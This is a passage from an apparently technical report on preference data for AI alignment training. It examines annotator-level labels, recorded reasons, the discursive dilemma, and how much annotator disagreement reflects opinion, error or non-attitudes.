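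The reply removes the strongest objection to ordinary training, at least for developers who collect comparisons on their own model's outputs. Developers who reuse a public dataset of other models' answers have less assurance. The reply does not remove the minimum loss of about η/2, which comes from information the votes don't capture. These are also worst cases, constructed to defeat the methods, and a typical population may lose much less. However, a particular group can still have a bad outcome when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives bounds that hold for several groups at once and compare each group's result with the best available for that group, but the developer has to specify the groups in advance.

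### What annotator-level labels would repair

Linking each person's judgments recovers much of the information that pooling loses. The 56% vote discussed earlier could come from a population with an offended minority or from one in which everybody slightly prefers the second response. If each person judges the pair twice, with independent errors, people in the uniform population give the same answer both times in 51% of cases. In the divided population they do so in 58%, because the offended minority always answers the same way. Shirali and colleagues show that two linked judgments per person are enough to estimate how much people's values vary, and they use the estimate to correct DPO. The correction is approximate, but it requires no names or demographic details.

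With a vote from every type of person on every pair, a developer can in principle recover the average exactly. Shirali and colleagues propose a method that uses only the pairs on which everyone agreed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that a panel unanimously picks the second response rather than the first depend on the sum of its members' value gaps. In a panel of ten from the 90/10 example, the nine majority members contribute 0.5 each and the minority member contributes −10.5, for a total of −6. Unanimous panels therefore choose the first response about 400 times as often as the second, which is the right verdict. But only about one panel in 6,400 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, no training formula of this direct kind can use the contested pairs and still guarantee the right answer. They suggest training a reward model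 for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation. Another approach, the distributional reward model, predicts a spread of scores instead of a single score.

Storing every annotator's labels does not help if training ignores which labels came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF, DPO and Nash learning still have a minimum loss of about η/2 when each person supplies several comparisons, because all three methods pool the comparisons across people.

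Many datasets also have too few judgments per person to fit a separate reward model for each annotator. HelpSteer3-Preference has far too few, at roughly 20 to 30 per annotator on average. Learning which types of annotator exist in the population is easier than learning one person's values, and Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to learn the types under certain structural conditions. To use this approach, a developer would have to assume that annotators fall into a manageable number of types.

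Strength of preference is harder to recover. In the 90/10 example, annotator-level labels would show that a tenth of people almost always reject the second response, but not how strongly they dislike it. If they valued it at −3, they would choose it about once in 34 comparisons. If they valued it at −10 but misclicked once in 34, the record would look the same. The second response has the higher average at −3 and the first has it at −10, so identifying the better response could depend on knowing the rate of misclicks. Comparisons with responses of intermediate quality would help, because several moderate gaps are easier to measure than one large gap.

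Xu and colleagues concede that two-way choices lose detail even when a dataset keeps every annotator's label, and they recommend collecting ratings as well. An ordinary rating scale might not change the outcome in this example, though. On the six-step scale of HelpSteer3-Preference, the majority would rate the second response slightly better (+1), and the strongest rating the offended minority could give is that the first is much better (−3). The average is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, so the second response still wins. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another possible clue to how strongly someone feels.

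Annotator-level labels are also limited by the question that annotators answered. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates lasting differences between people from indifference that a forced choice conceals. Recording who gave each label does not by itself show whether a person was indifferent or what they objected to. The tenth of people who reject the second response might be offended by its whole approach, or by one joke that the developer could have cut.

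## The case for keeping the reasons as well

Even a dataset that kept all five votes on the back-pain question would not show why annotators 1, 2 and 3 chose the cautious answer. Their reasons call for different changes to the model. Annotator 3 might prefer the direct answer if its tone were warmer, and annotator 2 might prefer it with warning signs added, but neither change would satisfy annotator 1, who distrusts medical advice from a chatbot.

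Votes can also make people look further apart than they are. Suppose annotator 1 thinks an appointment is the safest course, while annotator 4 thinks keeping active prevents lasting pain. Both want the user to recover, but they disagree about a medical fact. A developer who sees only their votes may treat this as a difference in taste and train the model to give each type of user the answer they like. With the annotators' reasons, the developer could check the medical evidence instead.

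Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, compared 101 papers on subjective annotation with the methods of qualitative research, in which researchers interpret interviews and other texts. They argue that labels record what annotators see in a text but not how they interpret it, and recommend asking annotators to explain their labels. They accept that projects that need only surface-level labels can do without these explanations.

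### What agreement can hide

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read one statement and decide whether a second is true, is false or could be either. This task is narrower than judging medical advice, but several of its datasets include explanations from the people who chose the labels.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators judge each of 225 statements twice, first against a photo's caption and later against the photo itself. For the 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement changed, the researchers compared each annotator's two explanations. Annotators kept both the label and the reason in 234 cases, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157. The labels alone would not show that the reason had changed in 40% of these cases. The photo gave the annotators new evidence, so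 the changes were not a sign of fickleness.

People who agree on a label may have different reasons for choosing it. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing out that the text doesn't mention something or drawing on background knowledge. In the LiveNLI dataset, when four annotators all chose the same label, any two of them gave the same kind of reason 62% of the time. When they split two against two, the figure was 60%, so annotators who all agreed on the label were barely more likely to give the same kind of reason. The gap was larger in a second dataset, VariErr, at 76% against 56%.

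For one LiveNLI item, annotators judged whether an author's hunches were unrealistic. Two gave the same reason, that the text doesn't say, but one answered "could be either" and the other "false". A third also answered "false", but because the author had offered evidence for the hunches. Grouping these three people by label would separate the two who gave the same reason and put one of them with the annotator who gave a different one.

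When a dataset records which annotator wrote each explanation, the explanations can also reveal annotators' lasting habits. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses two datasets of this kind to simulate individual annotators' labels and explanations together.

### When the reasons outvote the verdict

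Even a developer who cares only about the final verdict has cause to examine the reasons for it. Suppose three annotators may accept a response only if it is both accurate and safe.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the panel thinks the response is accurate and most thinks it is safe, but most would reject it, even though each annotator has applied the rule correctly. In 1986, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general version the discursive dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed a similar problem as early as 1837.

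The panel can settle the matter in two ways:

- Under the **conclusion-based procedure**, it votes only on whether to accept the response. The response fails.
- Under the **premise-based procedure**, it votes separately on accuracy and safety, then applies the rule to the results. The response passes.

Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) point out in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that the conclusion-based procedure leaves the group's view of the premises unspecified. A dataset that records only verdicts follows this procedure, whether or not its builders considered the alternative.

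Someone who has only the stored verdicts can't detect the conflict, even with annotator identifiers. The verdicts in this case are one yes and two noes. Each annotator who said no could have objected to accuracy, to safety or to both, so the two noes fit nine combinations of reasons. In seven of them, the two annotators share an objection and both procedures reject the response. In the other two, one annotator objects only to accuracy and the other only to safety, and the procedures give opposite answers.

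The political theorist Christian List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), examines how often majority judgments on the reasons conflict with the majority verdict. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of finding a response accurate and a 60% chance of finding it safe. Each then has only a 36% chance of finding it both, so a large panel will almost certainly judge the response accurate and safe in separate votes, yet reject it overall. In a panel of three, the chance of a conflict is about 12%. It would be lower if people who find a response accurate also tend to find it safe, as seems likely.

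Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose a response is accurate and safe, and five annotators each judge each premise correctly 65% of the time, with independent errors. An annotator must judge both premises correctly to accept the response, which happens 42% of the time. A vote on the verdict therefore accepts this good response 36% of the time, compared with 58% for votes on the premises. But the premise-based procedure also accepts bad responses more often. It accepts an accurate but unsafe response 18% of the time, compared with 8% for a vote on the verdict. A developer with a small panel who mainly wants to avoid dangerous answers might prefer to vote on the verdict. With more annotators, the premise-based procedure makes fewer errors of both kinds, while a vote on the verdict becomes more likely to reject the good response.

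Voting on the overall conclusion works better than voting on the reasons when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. List gives the example of experts checking a space shuttle. Each has a better than even chance of noticing that the shuttle is unsafe, but a less than even chance of naming the faulty part. No single part gets a majority against it, so the shuttle is cleared for launch under the premise-based procedure. Annotators could similarly sense that an answer is bad but blame different sentences. A developer can keep their reasons without putting them to a vote.

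There is also a case for keeping reasons private. List imagines legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific, one for religious and one for economic reasons, though a majority rejects each reason. On what he calls the minimal liberal account, they should protect the habitat and keep their reasons private, because they already agree on what to do and some may find others' reasons offensive.

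This is a good argument against making annotators agree on an official reason, but a weaker one against recording their individual reasons, because a reward model must score responses that nobody has voted on. Although Annotators 2 and 3 both chose the cautious back-pain answer, they could disagree about a new answer that is kind but omits the warning signs.

Recording reasons also makes it harder to choose how to combine people's judgments later. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when a group judges logically connected questions, no procedure can always give a consistent result while treating all people and all questions alike and settling every question.

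### Ways of recording a reason

Annotators can record their reasons in many forms. The table gives invented entries for the back-pain answers.

| Form | Example | What it adds to the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text | Highlights "numbness in a leg" | Which words mattered |
| Reason tag | Picks "safety" from a list | A reason that is easy to count and compare |
| Free-text rationale | "It tells me what would be an emergency" | The reason in the annotator's own words |
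| Critique | "Useful warning signs, but they come too late" | Strengths and faults, including ones that didn't decide the vote |
| Edited response | Moves the warning signs to the top | What a better answer would look like |
| Self-written criteria | "Names symptoms that need urgent care: very important" | A standard that also applies to other responses |
| Step-by-step marks | Marks each piece of advice as right or wrong | Where a fault occurs |
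| Thinking aloud | "Too long... no, the part about numbness is good" | The order of thoughts, including abandoned ones |
| Written review of other judgments | "A visit does cost money, but not if there's numbness" | How far one annotator accepts another's reason |

Quicker ways of recording reasons, such as highlights and tags, leave more to guesswork. Someone who highlights "numbness in a leg" may find the warning useful or alarming. *LiTEx* (2025) gives examples from language inference in which annotators highlighted the same words but explained their choice differently, and others in which they highlighted different words but gave the same explanation. Tags record only the reasons the designer listed, and two people who both pick "safety" may have opposite fears, one of a missed emergency and the other of an unnecessary painkiller.

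Longer forms of feedback carry more information but are harder to compare. An edited response shows exactly what the annotator would change but not why, and the annotator may fix a clumsy sentence that had no influence on their vote. Marking each step works better for a calculation than for a message whose main fault is its tone.

It also matters who writes the reason and when. An early dataset of explanations, e-SNLI, took existing labels and asked new annotators to explain the majority label. Their explanations give plausible reasons for each label, but don't record why the original annotators chose it. LiveNLI and VariErr instead collected each label and its explanation together from the same person.

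Even a sincere rationale may be incomplete. In the accuracy and safety example, the second annotator would probably write "this is unsafe" without mentioning whether the response is accurate. To detect the conflict, a developer would need each annotator's view on both points. Asking about each criterion separately would provide this, and asking annotators to review each other's reasons could too.

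### The Rich Annotation Object

The independent researcher Ivan Phan (2026), in *The Judgment Paradox*, combines several of these forms in a design called the Rich Annotation Object. It is a proposal published in April 2026, and he states that he has not tested it. Panels of three, five or seven experts would work through these steps:

1. Each annotator judges one or more responses without seeing anyone else's work. The annotator tags a main reason and optionally a second one, rates their own confidence, writes a short justification and notes what would improve the response.
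2. Each annotator then reads the others' judgments without names or credentials. For each one, the annotator says separately whether they accept the reasoning and whether they accept the verdict, and explains both answers in writing. They must justify agreement as well as disagreement, and they can answer "cannot evaluate".
3. Software assembles the record and classifies the disagreement, with human help in difficult cases. The seven categories include noise, differences between professional approaches, differences in values or culture, and an unclear prompt.
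4. The finished record holds every judgment, reason and review, along with the share of annotators who chose each response and a score from 0 to 1 for how contested the item is.

In Phan's example, five psychiatrists compare two replies to a user with suicidal thoughts. Three prefer the reply that puts immediate safety measures first, and two prefer the one that builds rapport. One psychiatrist in the majority reviews a colleague's case for rapport and accepts the reasoning, which she thinks would hold for a patient at lower risk, but she rejects the verdict because the danger here is acute. A majority label would record only that the first reply won. Her review identifies a condition under which she might have voted the other way, and a developer could turn it into a new test case.

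Phan would require annotators to justify their agreement in order to separate careful agreement from a shared liking for polished prose. He considers agreement stronger when annotators reach the same verdict for different reasons than when they share the same reason, and the design would flag such agreement as "robust".

The discursive dilemma shows a problem with this rule. The two annotators who reject the response do so for different reasons, and each thinks the other's reason is false. The first annotator thinks both reasons are false, so a majority rejects each one, but the design would still flag the agreement as robust. The peer reviews could be used to correct this, because each of the two would accept the other's verdict and reject the reasoning. Software could look for that pattern and send the item back for a closer look.

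The accuracy of the automatic categories also depends on the tags. Under the proposed design, an item counts as borderline if annotators cite the same kind of reason but reach different verdicts. But two annotators could reach different verdicts and both tag "safety" because they fear opposite dangers, and neither may find the case borderline.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler form of the second step. Four annotators labeled 500 language-inference items and explained each label. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. They did not endorse 11% of their own explanations.

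In one item, the text says a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the question is whether an insert can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered yes, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four annotators later rejected this, including the one who wrote it. Without the explanation, the yes vote might have been mistaken for a legitimate minority reading.

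The researchers then kept only the labels whose explanations at least two of the three other annotators accepted. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 on a chance-corrected scale. Some of this rise was to be expected, because the filter removes labels that few people support. Some variation still remained after filtering, with an average of 1.28 different labels per item.

The trial doesn't settle whether review corrects mistakes or produces conformity, because annotators saw their colleagues' explanations while reconsidering their own. Phan acknowledges the danger of conformity and cites Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people shifted their judgments toward those of a group. His main safeguard is that annotators commit to a first judgment before they see anyone else's, and that judgment stays in the record. This protects the first vote but doesn't ensure that the reviews are candid. The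 reviews also add work, since a panel of five would have to write 20 for every item.

### Could a developer infer the reasons later?

One objection to collecting reasons is that the dataset already contains the responses and the votes. If people consistently choose answers with warning signs, a developer can find that pattern in the data without asking anyone. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view.

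Their method converts both responses in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. To find out what a feature means, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which it is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. They test the resulting description on 300 other pairs and discard it if it doesn't fit. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

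Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. The features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A few readable features therefore capture much of what a reward model can learn from these votes.

The method also found that on LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, most of the refusals were proper responses to toxic requests. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for the feature and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with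 no measurable loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25%, so the original labels had made the model much worse than chance.

This repair didn't require anyone's stated reasons. The developer only had to know which kind of answer was winning and decide that it shouldn't be. Inference may well be the better tool for finding widespread faults in a dataset, since developers can run it on millions of votes that nobody explained.

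Movva and colleagues note that the features they found in preference data go along with people's choices but may not cause them, so the features may not explain why people voted as they did. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. A reward model trained on these votes could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

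The researchers worked this out by reading the responses, so the objection partly holds. But they first had to notice an odd result and then guess at its cause. A sentence such as "I didn't ask about the environment" would have stated the cause directly.

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote explanations, which could be compared directly with the features. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The test was lenient because it counted a match whenever the topic was the same, even if the annotator liked what the feature suggested they disliked. In one mismatch, an annotator praised a plot outline for its structure, while the strongest feature was about time management. Some mismatches may have occurred because annotators misreported their own reasons.

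Even with better features, a method that uses only the texts and votes must give annotators 1, 2 and 3 the same reason, because they saw the same two back-pain answers and cast the same vote. Annotator identifiers help somewhat. Movva and colleagues used them to estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority, and used such differences to predict individuals' later choices slightly better. A long enough record might similarly show that annotator 3 tends to choose warm answers, but it couldn't establish that warmth, rather than the warning signs, decided this particular vote.

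## How much disagreement is opinion, error or no opinion at all

People who want one agreed label expect most disagreement to be error, while those who want to keep every judgment expect much of it to be opinion. Researchers have tried to measure the mix by examining disputed pairs, asking the same person the same question twice, and having annotators review labels along with the explanations given for them. The results vary with the kind of item, and some of the best-known percentages measure less than they seem to.

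### What disputed pairs look like

*Diverging Preferences* examines two datasets of responses to open-ended requests, mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each annotator's two scores into a preference, counting a one-point gap as slight and a larger gap as significant. They also restored the most disputed pairs, which had been left out of HelpSteer2's public release.

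A pair counts as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.89 for the filtered HelpSteer3-Preference data.

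The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots |
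| Unclear task | 20% | 22% | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other acts as one |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat explained at two technical levels |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | A wrong method for a problem in number theory |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group |
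| Safety | 16% | 0% | Listing ways to discipline a pet physically, or objecting to the idea |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Helping with a video game about overthrowing the US government, or declining |
| Model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Attempting a garbled sum, or saying it can't be done |

Style is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. They differ most on safety and refusals, probably because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. The causes of disagreement therefore depend partly on which prompts a dataset's builders chose.

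*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and not from annotator error. The claim about tastes is plausible, but the study gives little support for the claim about error. The researchers assigned the causes themselves from the prompts and responses, without the annotators' reasons. When three of them coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The samples were also small. Even if the MultiPref percentages were based on all 150 pairs, the 14% attributed to errors would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

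A bigger problem is that the figures of 14% and 24% don't estimate how often annotators were wrong. "Errors" here means faults in the responses, such as invented facts. The list has no category for an annotator who misread the question or clicked at random, and no one could identify such an annotator by reading the pair of responses. A reader can see that one response is 300 words longer than the other, but not whether the difference affected anyone's vote.

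### Is there an opinion to record?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check whether people's answers are preferences at all before taking up the usual debate about how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on many policy issues, many people's answers had almost no correlation with their answers to the same question later. These people seemed to have no opinion, but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

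Other people form an opinion only when someone asks. Psychologists have found that people judge a treatment with a "90% survival rate" differently from one with a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people carry a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. A person who is asked about the back-pain pair might think of cost after paying a medical bill, or of safety after hearing about a friend's slipped disc.

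Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | What it is | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no opinion on the question | Show the same item again later and see whether the answer changes |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
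| Measurement artifact | A result of the task itself, such as confusion about the scale or a criterion that people read differently | Look for illogical answers on clear-cut items, and compare how groups of annotators interpret the criteria |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may not be fully settled | Check that it survives repetition and rewording, fits the person's related views and predicts what they choose |

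They also recommend reversing the order of the responses, since some people favour whichever they see first.

Non-attitudes are a problem for all three positions on what to keep. If five people with no opinion click at random, they split 3 to 2 in 20 of the 32 possible vote records, or 62.5% of the time. A majority vote then records a random result as the group's preference. A soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 looks the same as a real division of opinion, and annotator identifiers add nothing unless the same people answer again. Written reasons might help, but a cooperative person with no opinion can make up a reason too.

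### When people rate the same thing twice

To find out how often this happens, Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' responses from 1 to 100. They found 136 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical items at least 15 points apart, about 20% of all comparisons between such items. That figure overstates the instability, because in 71 of the cases the prompt or the response differed, and a different response may deserve a different rating. Excluding those cases, and any in which different models wrote the two responses, left 44 cases with an average gap of 35 points.

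They classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that could seem balanced or evasive. An annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, probably because they hadn't read it the first time.

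The 57% is a share of the answers that changed, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. If, for example, the 44 cases were a tenth of all repeated ratings, the non-attitudes among them would be under 6% of the total. Selecting inconsistent cases also excludes nearly all genuine preferences, because those are identified by their stability. The exact-match requirement probably overrepresents stock exchanges, since short greetings and thanks recur word for word more often than long answers do. Such exchanges made up 18 of the 44 cases.

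The selection also misses some non-attitudes, because someone with no opinion can look consistent by chance. Two ratings picked at random from a 100-point scale fall within 15 points of each other about 28% of the time.

All 18 routine exchanges, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases about taste, values or creative tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, so much of this pattern follows from their method. The raw ratings show more firmly that some people rate the same greeting very differently when they see it again.

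### When the wording changes

Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. *PluriHarms* found that ratings depended on both the prompt and the person. No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so the team looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three equivalent. On these three, the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

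| Equivalent prompts about | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% |

One annotator gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Inattention does not seem to fully explain this, because annotators who failed attention checks had been excluded and the rest told clear cases apart. On the four pairs that did differ in meaning, only 7.9% of paired ratings scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

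The large gaps can be attributed to wording alone only if the prompts were really equivalent, and one researcher decided that they were. This is doubtful for the security prompts, because one asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" and has no such assurance. For a pair of prompts about self-injury, the same researcher counted a statement of safe intent as a real difference that should lower the harm rating. An annotator who applied that rule to the security prompts would have rated them differently and looked inconsistent. The Goldman Sachs result is also a poor guide to ordinary fluctuation, because both prompts averaged 6 out of 100, leaving little room for ratings to fall.

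Even a real change of answer may have a good reason. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and the long one is better if it may slip, so the right preference depends on how well the annotator thinks the car will drive. In an experiment, they changed participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed too. A consistency test alone would make these people seem to have no settled values, even though only their beliefs about the agent's abilities had changed.

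### Do unsteady answers change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that noise in the ratings doesn't cancel out, because the annotators they rated as inconsistent also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. They simulated panels of five annotators and report that filtering out the inconsistent ones changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The details weaken this result. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines the two, keeping only the more consistent half flips about 11%. The simulation also lacks a comparison with a random half of the annotators, which would show how many verdicts flip simply because different people are voting.

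A deeper problem is that the measure of inconsistency compares a person's ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. It divides the variance of a person's ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for a random set of prompts that the person rated. Suppose one annotator rates a question about avoiding self-injury at 10 and a request for methods at 90, while another rates both at 90. The measure counts the first annotator's distinction between the prompts as inconsistency. Filtering could therefore remove careful or permissive annotators along with careless ones, and replace a fair verdict with a stricter one. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

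Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in this measure, so a developer can't use them to screen out unsteady annotators in advance.

### When people choose between the same two responses again

The PRISM and PluriHarms analyses use ratings of single items, but most preference training uses choices between two responses. A person in a generous mood may rate both responses 20 points higher and still prefer the same one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, provides a more direct test. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their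 models only on the "much better" pairs.

The rate at which people give the same answer twice sets a baseline for disagreement between people. Suppose everyone has a fixed preference but clicks the wrong response with probability e. The chance of giving the same answer twice is (1 − e)² + e², which equals 68% when e is 0.2. Two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. A panel of four would be unanimous with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or 41%, so it would split on 59% of pairs of responses without any difference of opinion.

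That is more than the 39% of pairs that diverged in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because ten people judging personalised answers are a small and unusual sample, MultiPref allowed ties, and its researchers excluded pairs with only slight preferences. A count of disputed pairs can't establish how much of the disagreement in a dataset is opinion unless some annotators judged the same pairs twice.

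People answer some questions much more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the two responses in reverse order. The repeat ratings were always within one point of the same person's first rating. Ratings by different annotators were that close only 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the kind of similarity. One point is a lenient margin on a five-point scale, but it was the same for both comparisons, so the extra disagreement between people suggests a lasting difference in how they judge similarity.

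### Separating mistakes from valid variation

A changed answer doesn't show which answer was the mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues addressed this in VariErr, their language-inference dataset, by using annotators' later reviews of their own explanations. They count a label as valid variation if at least one annotator who explained it still thinks their explanation makes sense, and as an error if none do.

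By this rule, 37.6% of items had at least one error, but the annotators withdrew only about 15% of their labels (129 of 878, counting each label once per item). Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and the items kept an average of 1.5 valid labels each. Most of the variety in this dataset therefore remained after the annotators reconsidered their labels. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these items, so ordinary text would probably show less error and less variation.

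Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them. Of the bottom 100, 42 were errors, and annotators still stood by the other 58. The error rate for labels in general was 15%, so rarity is a useful warning sign. But deleting rare labels would have removed more valid readings than mistakes. Ranking labels by how the other annotators reviewed the explanations for them did slightly better, with 47 errors in the bottom 100. Ranking by votes from 100 crowd workers, who gave no explanations, did worse, with 35 errors.

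An annotator may stand by an explanation that was not the original reason for the label. In choice blindness experiments, people have defended choices they never made.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed VariErr with a statistical model that separates four sources of variation:

- **Item difficulty:** some statements are hard for everyone.
- **Annotator tendency:** some people are stricter or less careful on every item.
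- **Momentary noise:** the same person has good and bad moments.
- **Interpretation:** a person has a settled reading of an item that differs from other people's.

Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus. This is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items. But the odds that annotators rejected their own labels were about a third lower on those items. Ambiguity seems to have allowed several defensible readings. If it had mainly confused annotators, they should have rejected more of their own labels.

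Chew and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a task has one right answer or several. They measure how much of the variation in reviewers' approval of explanations comes from the item, the reviewer, the writer, or the pairing of writer and reviewer. If most of it comes from the item, annotators are probably estimating one shared answer. If some pairs of people consistently understand each other better than other pairs do, they may have different but coherent interpretations.

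Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the second description better, but their estimates are mixed. Of the variance that the model assigns to these sources, about 49% comes from how readily a reviewer approves of anything, 40% from the item and only 10% from particular combinations of people. A strict reviewer doesn't necessarily interpret the text differently from a lenient one. The researchers accept that even the 10% could come from shared training or a shared shortcut. All of these shares are uncertain because there were only four annotators.

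### Recognisable people, uncertain opinions

If annotators answered at random, nobody could identify them from their answers. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tests this on VariErr by training a program to guess which of the four annotators wrote a label and its explanation. The researchers first removed as much of the content that came from the item as they could. From a single explanation, the program was right about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With an average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

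The researchers also shuffled the annotators' names among the explanations for each item 5,000 times. The annotators' writing styles differed much more in the real data than in the shuffled data, so the items alone couldn't explain the differences.

This is good evidence that individuals have lasting habits, but those habits include how long their explanations are and how often they use words such as "might". Someone could make up an opinion on the spot and still write it down in a recognisable style. The labels are more relevant to the question of opinion. One annotator chose "could be either" most often, while another most often chose "false". This difference might reflect considered views of what counts as proof, or just habits of caution. Because the result for single explanations was weak, a developer can learn little about a person's outlook from one annotated item.

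### Which items carry which disagreement

Non-attitudes are most likely when the responses give people little reason to prefer one, as with greetings or two answers of nearly equal quality. Forcing people to choose makes the problem worse. A developer who drops such votes, or allows ties, probably loses little information. Confident votes deserve more trust, though people also reversed or abandoned about a quarter of those in the three-day retest.

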